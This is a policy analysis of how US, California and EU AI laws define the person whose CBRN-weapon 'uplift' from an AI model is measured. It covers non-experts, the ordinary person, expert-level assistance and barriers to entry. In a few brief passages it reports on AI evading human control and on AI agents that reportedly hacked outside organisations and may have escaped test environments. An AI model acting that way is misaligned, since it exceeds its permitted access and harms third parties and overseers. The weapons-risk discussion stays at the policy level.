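# Reference actors in AI uplift law: ordinary persons, non-experts and expert-level assistance

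## What uplift is and where each law places a person in the test

Uplift, in AI policy, is the increase in a person's chance of success at a harmful task when they gain access to an AI model in addition to the resources they already have. The discussion mostly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the science behind these weapons is public, and trained people have further knowledge and practical skill. Legislators therefore learn little from the fact that a model can answer questions about the science, as a library can. They need to know how much the model adds to what a given person could already do.

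The person in the test varies from text to text. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) refers to "non-experts". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, exempts information that an "ordinary person" could already access. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, uses the phrase "expert-level assistance". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces that law in full. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to lowered "barriers to entry" without specifying whose, in a passage reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

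The reference actor is the person, real or hypothetical, whose ability or access a legal text uses as its yardstick. The choice of reference actor can decide a case, because the same model may greatly help one person and not help another at all.

### Measuring uplift

For a person *i* and a particular harmful task, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

U(*i*) = P(success for *i* with the model) − P(success for *i* at the baseline)

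The baseline is whatever *i* could do or find without the model. One person might have a search engine and a public library, while another might have a staffed laboratory and twenty years of practice. The *i* in the formula matters because, strictly speaking, a model has uplift only for a particular person.

In a hypothetical example, a specialist with advanced training and hands-on experience in the relevant field succeeds at a task 90% of the time with or without the model, so the uplift is zero. The same model raises the chance of success on that task from 20% to 50% for a science graduate from a different field, an uplift of 30 percentage points. A regulator would see a great deal of danger in the model when testing it on the graduate and none when testing it on the specialist.

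A lay person, someone with no relevant scientific training, might go from a 0.1% chance of success to 2%. By the formula that is an uplift of 1.9 points, far less than the graduate's 30, but the lay person is now 20 times as likely to succeed and the graduate only 2.5 times. Which of them gains more therefore depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The difference between the two success rates is a better guide to harm than their ratio. Multiplied by the number of attempts, it gives the expected number of extra successes: 19 for a thousand attempts by such lay people, 3 for ten attempts by such graduates. The ratio cannot give this figure without the baseline, since a rise from one in a billion to one in fifty million is also twentyfold. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. The ratio is still useful because a twentyfold rise is a sign that a task is coming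 within reach of a new class of people, which can be easy to miss when the difference is only two percentage points.

The difference has a quirk of its own. It can never exceed one minus the baseline, so the specialist at 90% has at most ten points to gain, however good the model. Read carelessly, that makes specialists look irrelevant to AI policy. But the limit holds only for the task in question. Swap in a harder one, with a worse outcome, at which the same specialist would succeed one time in twenty, and there is plenty of room for uplift again. A complete test therefore has to fix the task as well as the person. (Uplift can also be negative, if a model's confident mistakes send somebody down the wrong path.)

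### Three places for a person or a skill level

Drafters can refer to a person at more than one point in an uplift test, and where that person appears matters as much as what the person is called.

One position in the test is the recipient, the person the model helps. A drafter who specifies the recipient sets the *i* in the formula. If the recipient is a novice, evidence about how the model helps professors is irrelevant.

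A law can also use an imagined person to set the baseline, which is what counts as already available. This person need not be the one who receives the help. A law could compare a model's output with what a member of the public could find, even if the user in the case has a doctorate in microbiology.

A drafter can also grade the quality of the help by comparing it with what a person of a certain skill would provide. The test then sets the skill of an imagined adviser, and the person taking the advice could be anyone. Quality is not part of the formula and does not determine the amount of uplift. Expert-level advice may give no uplift to someone who is already an expert or who lacks the manual skill to act on it.

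The four texts fill these places differently. Biden's 2023 order defines "dual-use foundation models" as large, broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its leading example of such a task is lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, which makes non-experts the recipients. The order's 33 lettered definitions include "omics" and "Open RAN" but not "non-expert". A later clause on safety testing names a different recipient, "non-state actors", for biological weapons only. That label depends on affiliation, so it covers both a lone teenager and a well-funded terrorist laboratory.

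The California Legislature defined "critical harm" in SB 1047 to include the creation or use of a CBRN weapon with mass casualties, where an AI model caused or "materially enabled" it. The definition did not specify who had to receive the model's help. Under the bill's exceptions, harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than the regulated models. The ordinary person was therefore part of the baseline rather than the recipient of the help.

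SB 53's test depends on the level of help a model gives. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. In the text that AGORA archives, one listed kind is a model's provision of expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, and the text specifies no recipient. A baseline rule excludes information publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, but it doesn't refer to an ordinary person, as the earlier bill did. New York and Illinois later copied the expert-level wording.

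The EU Act does not specify who receives the uplift, so the barriers in its recital could be a lay person's or a government laboratory's. The safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice, which circulates as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), refers to barriers to entry "for malicious actors". This identifies the recipient by intent but sets no level of skill. Under the same sentence, a model also poses a CBRN risk if it significantly increases "the potential impact achieved". This is the change of task from the worked example, where a specialist who has already cleared every barrier can still gain.

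| Text | Operative words | Place filled | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Recipient | Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Baseline | The Legislature passed it on 28 and 29 August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024; never law |
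| California SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" | Quality of the help | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | "barriers to entry can be lowered" | None | The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Recipient, by intent only | The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 | Voluntary |

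Two of the rows cover measures that are not in force. The notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* record that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after it passed. Both are still useful for comparison because they show options that drafters considered and put into final wording.

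Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the EU AI Act to give companies more time to comply with its rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) explains that it did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendment into account, keeps 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for those models, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the change that day. Older models may have longer. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, puts enforcement in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

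### What turns on the definition

Biden's order required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to tell the federal government about their training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It did not prohibit releasing a model that did badly in these tests. The reporting duty applied whether or not a company had found that its model helped non-experts. Until the Commerce Secretary wrote technical conditions, the trigger was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Computing power therefore decided who had to report, while the non-expert clause described the danger. A model capable of the dangerous tasks fell within the definition even if the company had fitted protections against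 misuse.

SB 1047 would have gone much further. It applied, at first, to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Most importantly, the bill barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The ordinary person therefore affected which models could be released, because harm from information that such a person could already find did not count as critical harm under the ban.

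SB 53 mainly requires developers to produce documentation, much of it public. Developers of models above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute, as archived by AGORA, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on release. The term "expert-level assistance" affects which dangers a company must look for, document and describe truthfully. Large developers set their own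 thresholds for deciding when a model is capable enough to worry about.

In Europe, the recital helps to interpret the Act but imposes no duties. Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in part, requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, with adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code is one way to comply, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, with xAI signed up to the safety chapter alone. CBRN risk is one of four systemic risks that the Code specifies for every signatory. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's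 *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must identify and analyse such risks and decide whether they are acceptable before it places a model on the market. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add protections and assess the model again.

The Commission's AI Office says it prefers to settle doubts through technical talks with providers. If talks fail, it can demand information or access to a model, order mitigations, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Of the texts now in force in California and the EU, only the European one lets a regulator take a model off the market, and only that one does not specify whose barriers count.

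## Non-experts in the 2023 US order and barriers to entry in the EU rules

The 2023 US order and the EU rules both describe AI's contribution to CBRN weapons as lowering barriers, but only the order specifies that the barriers are lowered for non-experts. Nobody has had to apply the order's wording since Trump revoked the order, but it remains the clearest attempt to define the recipient of uplift by lack of skill.

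### The wording of section 3(k)(i)

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives three examples of how a model's performance at certain tasks could pose a serious risk. The first is by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks, so a developer could not rely on weak results from the unmodified model.

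The order sets no figure for "substantially", although it gives exact figures for computing power. Anyone applying the clause would have had to choose both a measure and a cut-off. The lay person's gain in the earlier hypothetical seems substantial when expressed as a twentyfold ratio, but much less so as a difference of 1.9 percentage points.

"Barrier of entry" is singular, and this matters when a model helps with only part of the work. Suppose a non-expert's overall chance is the product of the chances at three stages:

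P(success) = P(design) × P(production, given a design) × P(use, given a weapon)

If the chances of success at the three stages are 10%, 1% and 10%, the chance of completing all three is 0.01%. If a model raises the chance at the design stage to 90% and leaves the other two unchanged, the overall chance rises only to 0.09%. The model has nearly removed the barrier to designing a weapon, but almost all of the barrier to a usable one remains.

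The order joins its four verbs with "or", which supports counting such a model, since lowering the barrier to any one of the activities would be enough. The verbs also cover quite different people. Design is largely desk work, which a chatbot can help with directly. Synthesis is laboratory work and depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Someone who acquires a weapon by theft or purchase may need no science at all.

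In 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) paraphrased the clause in its advice on openly released models. NTIA's *Public Safety* describes the risk that non-experts use models to "design and access information about" CBRN weapons, and "potentially" to synthesize, produce, acquire or use them. The agency added the reference to information, which would make the test much easier to meet, because a model can inform a lay person about a weapon without improving that person's chance of making one.

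The words "such as by" make all three listed items examples. The test itself is the general phrase about serious risk, which does not specify who must be helped. A model that helped only trained microbiologists towards a mass-casualty weapon could therefore have met the definition. Courts often read general words in the light of the examples beside them, and a company might have argued for a narrower reading because the only CBRN example concerns novices. But the other two examples, powerful automated cyber-attacks and the evasion of human control, do not depend on a user's skill. All three involve grave harm, which is a reason to think that help to specialists would have counted too.

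### Who counts as a non-expert

The word "non-expert" is undefined, and its meaning depends on what the person is not an expert in. That could be science in general, the relevant field, practical work in that field, or the particular weapon. Each choice gives a wider group of non-experts than the one before.

| Meaning of "non-expert" | Who counts | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person | People with no relevant scientific training | Every graduate in a relevant science |
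| Untrained in the field | Lay people, and scientists from other fields, such as a physicist attempting biology | Anyone with a degree in the field |
| No practical experience in the field | The people above, and biology graduates who have never run an experiment on their own | Working laboratory scientists |
| Not a specialist in the weapon | The people above, and working scientists whose own subject is a different one | The few people with experience of the agent or weapon itself |

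Historical cases show how much depends on the choice of reference actor. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons programme failed. Its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology. According to one hypothesis, he misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents. He also failed at a laboratory step despite having the written protocol. Sandbrink thinks a capable AI assistant might have helped with both, though the cult had other problems. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist for such work, Rauf Ahmed, was a microbiologist who specialised in food production.

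Endo and Ahmed would be non-experts only in the widest sense in the table. If the order used "non-experts" to mean only lay people, its main example excluded the kind of person that two terrorist groups had put in charge. Ordinary usage does not support such a narrow meaning, since few people would call a food microbiologist an expert in weapons or a physicist an expert in virology. But ordinary usage does not settle whether the relevant subject is biology or biological weapons, and Endo's status depends on the answer. Some AI companies use "non-expert" in their own risk thresholds and face the same problem.

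A developer's interpretation of "non-experts" would also have changed its test results. In the earlier hypothetical, the science graduate gained far more from the model than the lay person did. Two developers testing the same model under the same clause could therefore have reported a small effect or a large one, depending on whether they tested only lay people or recruited graduates.

### The case for naming non-experts, and what it misses

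The best argument for the order's choice of non-experts is that helping them increases the number of people who can do harm. Sandbrink describes a world before these AI tools in which most individuals could not get biological agents and only a small number of actors could cause large-scale harm. Specialists are already close to that group, so explaining what they already know adds little to the risk, whereas the same explanation can bring new people into the group. These newcomers are also harder to watch, because a working specialist usually has an employer, colleagues and a laboratory with rules about materials, while someone working alone with a chatbot may have none of these.

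A further concern about newcomers is the number of attempts. Sandbrink argues that if AI assistants make laboratory work look achievable, more groups and individuals may try it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. The uplift formula misses this effect because it compares a person's chances with and without a model and assumes the person makes the attempt in both cases. A test based on barriers to entry comes closer to capturing it.

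A rule that names non-experts still needs a baseline. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that "biorisk is already possible without AI, even for non-experts", because the basic information and resources are available by other means. If so, the barrier was already lower than the order's clause might suggest, and "substantially" would have to mean a large change from what non-experts can do with a search engine. CSET also advised assessing specific scenarios and actors individually, which is hard to reconcile with a single standard for everyone.

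The main objection is that a model can be dangerous without helping non-experts at all. A tool whose output only a trained biologist can interpret does not lower the barrier for non-experts, so the order's CBRN example does not cover it, even if it lets the biologist produce something far worse than before. The order's general wording about serious risk might still have covered the tool, but a company deciding what to test would probably have started with the danger the order described specifically.

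Many such tools would have fallen outside the definition because a dual-use foundation model had to be trained on broad data, work across a wide range of contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA noted in its *Recommendations* that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions. It thought that Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, met most of the conditions. Size was also a poor guide to general ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few parameters to qualify but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

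The order partly made up for this by setting a lower computing threshold for reporting on models trained mainly on biological sequences. Still, the size condition excluded many specialist tools regardless of whom they helped, so even a broad definition of "non-expert" would not have brought them in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes no comparable actor in the newer US order on frontier models, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. In its account, classified benchmarks of cyber capability determine which models the order covers.

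### What recital 110 adds to Article 3(65)

The EU legislature used almost the same list of activities as the American order: weapons development, design, acquisition and use. Recital 110, as the European Commission reproduces it, refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" but does not say for whom. The legislature attributed the concern to unnamed "international approaches" and listed it as one of many examples, alongside self-replicating models and disinformation.

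Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. Under settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital has no binding force of its own, and nobody can rely on one to depart from an article or contradict its wording. It can help interpret an unclear article. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of another part of the Code, follows the usual method of looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. Under this method, a recital is mainly evidence of context and purpose.

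Article 3(65) of the Act contains the binding definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the series of businesses that build on a model). The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on matters such as public health and security. The definition contains no reference to weapons, barriers to entry or levels of skill.

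So the recital cannot limit the law to novices or to lowered barriers. A model that helped a few specialists cause a catastrophe could pose a systemic risk under Article 3(65) even if it lowered no barrier for anyone else. Making a dangerous task easier for a handful of people would not be enough by itself, because a regulator would still have to link that change to an impact large enough to fall under the article.

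Article 3(65) also contains a baseline of sorts, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to those capabilities. On their view, if ordinary older models already give a novice the same help as a new model, that help is not a systemic risk of the new model. This approach compares models with each other, whereas the uplift formula compares the same person with and without a model.

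The recital has had most of its practical effect through the Code. The drafters took it into account when they wrote the list of "specified systemic risks". A company that signs the Code must treat every risk on that list, including CBRN, as identified, regardless of its own analysis of the model.

### The entry floor and the ceiling of harm

Appendix 1.4(1) of the Code covers risks from enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". Both clauses apply to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or related materials, a longer list than the four verbs in Biden's order. Only the first clause refers to malicious actors. Because the appendix also covers accidents, the second could also cover a well-meaning laboratory that accidentally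 released something more dangerous than it could have made without the model.

The thinking behind the pair is clearest in Sandbrink's paper, from the first months after GPT-4, which separates two ways in which AI could make biological misuse worse. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, could give more people access to existing capabilities. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other agents, could extend what the most capable people can do. The first effect is usually called lowering the floor, and the second, which increases the worst outcome that the most capable could achieve, is called raising the ceiling of harm. Sandbrink set out the combinations in a grid, outlined below.

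| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | Few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people gain the existing capabilities |
| With biological design tools | The worst possible harm increases | More people gain the increased capabilities |

The distinction can be written as a sum. For each group of actors *i*, let *n* be the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *s* the harm done by a success:

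Expected harm = Σ *n*(*i*) × *p*(*i*) × *s*(*i*)

Lower barriers raise *p*, and also *n* if more people decide to try, while a higher ceiling raises *s*. This is consistent with the Code, whose signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Whether many novices add more risk than a few specialists depends on the sizes of these terms, which can't be determined from the two clauses.

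The barriers clause mainly concerns novices, because people already in the field gain little from lower barriers to entry. How much a model can help novices depends on the kind of skill they lack. Sandbrink expected little near-term change in "somatic" tacit knowledge, the muscle memory of laboratory work. An AI assistant could help more with "weak" tacit knowledge, such as small adjustments to a protocol that nobody has written down but somebody could explain, and with "communal" knowledge, which normally requires people from several disciplines. In the longer term, laboratory robots that take instructions from a language model could also reduce the need for manual skill.

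The impact clause mainly concerns skilled actors, because advice on making an agent more harmful is of little use to someone who could not produce the ordinary version. Sandbrink thought that designing an optimised pathogen would take significant skill, time and resources even with AI tools, and that few people with those skills would want to do it. Such an event is unlikely but worth regulating because the outcome would be severe.

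The match is not exact in either direction. Specialists can also face barriers, as the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes did when they struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. AI agents that did the work of a team would lower that barrier for a small group of trained people. Conversely, a design tool whose output worked without laboratory testing could help people with little skill. A language model could also give them a plain-language interface to a tool that now needs an expert operator.

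Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time and wanted controlled studies comparing AI with the internet. The evidence then available included a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training gathered worrying information with a chatbot's help, but no comparison group used a search engine. The paper's division by type of software has also become less reliable, as Sandbrink expected it might, because language models trained further on biological data could turn out to be the best design tools. The Code's clauses describe effects rather than types of software, so a single general-purpose model can fall under both clauses.

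### Number, capacity and motivation

The Code covers the actors more directly in Appendix 1.3.3(9), an entry in a list of possible sources of systemic risk. The entry concerns the balance between offence and defence, including "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model". It is the closest the EU rules come to describing the person whom the recital left out.

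The potential number of actors depends partly on the barriers to entry, because lower barriers let more people misuse a model. Capacity includes skill, money and equipment, so the difference between a lay person and a staffed laboratory matters to the assessment. Neither the Act's recital nor the American clause mentions motivation, which can change the assessment, particularly for states. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq probably held back from using its own because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. A design tool that made such weapons more predictable could make them attractive to a government that could already build them.

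That case is hard to fit under the two clauses in Appendix 1.4(1). The government faces no barrier to entry that the tool lowers, and the weapon need not kill more people than an older one would. A regulator could say that a weapon a state is willing to use has a greater "potential impact achieved", but the wording does not require that conclusion. The reference to motivation gives the regulator a better argument.

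It is less clear how strongly Appendix 1.3.3(9) binds a company. The Code treats the entries in the list as potential sources of risk to consider when identifying systemic risks, but CBRN risk is already on the specified list, so a signatory does not need this analysis to identify it. The factors become relevant again later, when a signatory must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is and take into account what it gathered while identifying risks. Estimating the likelihood of a deliberate attack would be difficult without some view of how many people might attempt one and what they could do.

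### How far the Code covers both groups

The EU choice has better coverage than the American one. A provider cannot dismiss a model's help to specialists by arguing that the rules concern novices, or its help to novices by arguing that experts learn nothing new. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set that must be read as the minimum. The glossary extends each definition to grammatical variants, so this rule also governs "This includes" in Appendix 1.4(1), and a signatory must consider at least the two clauses. The "such as" in Biden's order allowed for other dangers but did not require anyone to look for them.

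To turn this coverage into tests, signatories develop their own "systemic risk scenarios", and the number and detail of the scenarios need only be "appropriate". One company might imagine a lone novice with a subscription and another a team of trained biologists, so their tests would measure different things. When evaluators try to draw out a model's full abilities, they must at least match the skill of the "misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. A company that starts with an unsophisticated attacker therefore has a lower minimum to meet, although it must also use state-of-the-art techniques.

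The Code does not require any particular kind of person to take part in the tests. It mentions human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model, as one example of a method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. Its qualification requirements apply to the evaluators, and it treats a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as an indication of competence. The companies also write the risk tiers that help them decide whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Companies can express the estimate of risk as a word, such as "moderate".

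Both clauses use "significantly", which the glossary does not define. A company could defend a threshold of two percentage points or of twenty, or a comparison of ratios. In cases of doubt, the Code requires readers to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of Article 3(65). This favours focusing on the worst outcomes, where even a small rise in probability may matter, but it sets no numerical threshold.

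The Code precisely describes some of the attackers who might steal a model, but has no equivalent description of the person who might misuse one to build a weapon. To protect models from theft, companies must plan for threats including "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have no prior access to the target. The Code could describe potential weapon builders in a similar way, for instance as two biology graduates with six months and a modest budget, and a second description could cover a well-equipped specialist team.

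There are reasons to leave the actor open. If the rules fix a profile, companies may test only that profile, which is the weakness of the order's non-expert example. Capabilities also change quickly, so a description that suited the models of 2025 might miss the people who matter two years later. But the same argument would apply to thieves of model weights, and there the drafters solved the problem by making the attacker they described a minimum.

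A company can also avoid some of the work by comparing a new model with a reference model. It may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to doubt its safety. A model that passes does not need independent external evaluation. The comparison may be sensible for small updates, but it does not identify whom either model helps.

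### Biological models that may fall outside the rules

The impact clause has a gap like the one the size condition creates in the American order. The Code's safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the tools most closely associated with raising the ceiling of harm may not be general-purpose. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, reads the Code as recognising both more attacks and more devastating ones, and argues that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models undermine the second concern. The guidelines' main criterion for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

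The test case is ESM3, a protein model. Its large version was trained with about 10^24 operations, so it passes the computing criterion, but its output is protein sequences. Hopkins suggests two ways to classify it as a general-purpose model. The AI Office could accept that protein sequences are a language, since the guidelines do not specify human language in the criterion itself. Or it could use an exception for models that miss the criterion but show significant generality across a wide range of distinct tasks. Neither would automatically subject ESM3 to the stricter duties, because the Act's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations. The AI Office can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

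Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) also examined ESM3, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, because they found the Act's wording ambiguous. They assessed the model against the steps of the biorisk chain and concluded that placing providers of such models under the systemic-risk duties would be desirable. This is an argument about what the law should achieve, and the need for it shows that the legal position is uncertain. Critics might object that regulation would slow useful biology, but Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest rules and that models developed solely for research are exempt.

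For now, the impact clause is most certain to apply when a large general-purpose model helps a specialist. Whether it applies to a dedicated design tool depends on definitions unrelated to reference actors.

### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. It will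 probably not clarify how much help a would-be weapon maker must receive.

The Commission's October publication on the Code does not clarify it either. It deals with the people inside a company who are responsible for managing risk.

Testing by the AI Office may prove more informative. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it belonged to a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, which will spend three years helping the Office to evaluate CBRN risks. The consortium will monitor how AI might expand access to such threats, which is the concern of the barriers clause. Part of SecureBio's work, however, is to calibrate AI performance against expert benchmarks. Matching an expert on a test shows the quality of a model's answers, but how much a novice can do with those answers and how much extra harm an expert could cause with them are separate measurements.

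GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that providers still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare companies' results. GovAI, itself a member of the consortium, recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. It also wants companies to evaluate their trusted access programmes, which have received less consistent attention than ordinary public deployment. Programmes that give vetted professionals a less restricted model are directly relevant to the impact clause, because their users are likely to be the skilled people whom a test on novices leaves out.

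Some of GovAI's recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Guidance would be quicker. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any guidance on the Act that the Office issues, so the Office could describe a minimum set of actors, or define "significantly" numerically, without revising the Code. The chairs of the drafting group recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027.

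## The ordinary person in California's SB 1047

The 2023 order and the EU Code both describe the people a model might help, whereas SB 1047 uses its "ordinary person" only to set the baseline of what someone could find without the model. A court applying the bill would have had to consider both the wrongdoer who used the model and a hypothetical member of the public who did not.

### Section 22602(g)

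The California Legislature put most of the test into the definition of "critical harm". The first half lists the harms, which a covered model (one above the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost) or a derivative of it must have "caused or materially enabled". The first is the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that results in mass casualties. The second is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it. The third is conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The second and third count only if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other grave harms of comparable severity also count.

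The second half of the bill's definition of "critical harm" lists three exclusions. The first covers harms from information that a model outputs, if that information is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The second covers harms from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do. The third covers harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

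The ordinary-person exclusion covered only information. If an AI agent ordered supplies or ran laboratory equipment for a user, the developer could not have relied on the exclusion, even if the user could have read how to do the work in a library. This limit mattered little for the chatbots of 2024 but would matter more for agents now.

The bill defined fifteen terms, but not "ordinary person", "materially enabled" or "mass casualties". Its definition of "person" included companies, associations and groups acting together. Read literally, this would have let a developer argue that the baseline is what an ordinary company could find with its subscriptions and research staff. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since "ordinary person" usually means a member of the public.

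### How the ordinary person entered the bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its text named no reference actor for the first six months. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the 20 March version centred on "hazardous capability", which a model had if it could help someone cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

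That wording is close to the uplift formula because it compares the same harm with and without the model. But it lacks the *i*, since the text did not specify for whom the harm had to be difficult. A harm that is difficult for a lay person may be easy for a state laboratory. The March version mentioned experts only as people who might modify a model. A capability counted even if it emerged only after "third-party experts" had trained the model further or otherwise altered it.

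In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the comparison of difficulty with an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, explains that under the comparison, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot's stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The committee chose the new wording because Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had only meant to excuse information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online.

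The committee called its own solution imperfect. It worried that advanced AI would in effect receive the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also noted that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

The June text had another weakness that the committee did not mention. Because it did not say who had to be able to access the information, "publicly accessible" could cover anything in print, including papers that only a few hundred people would know how to find. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is scattered through such papers, so a developer could have claimed the exclusion for the kind of help that most worried the bill's supporters.

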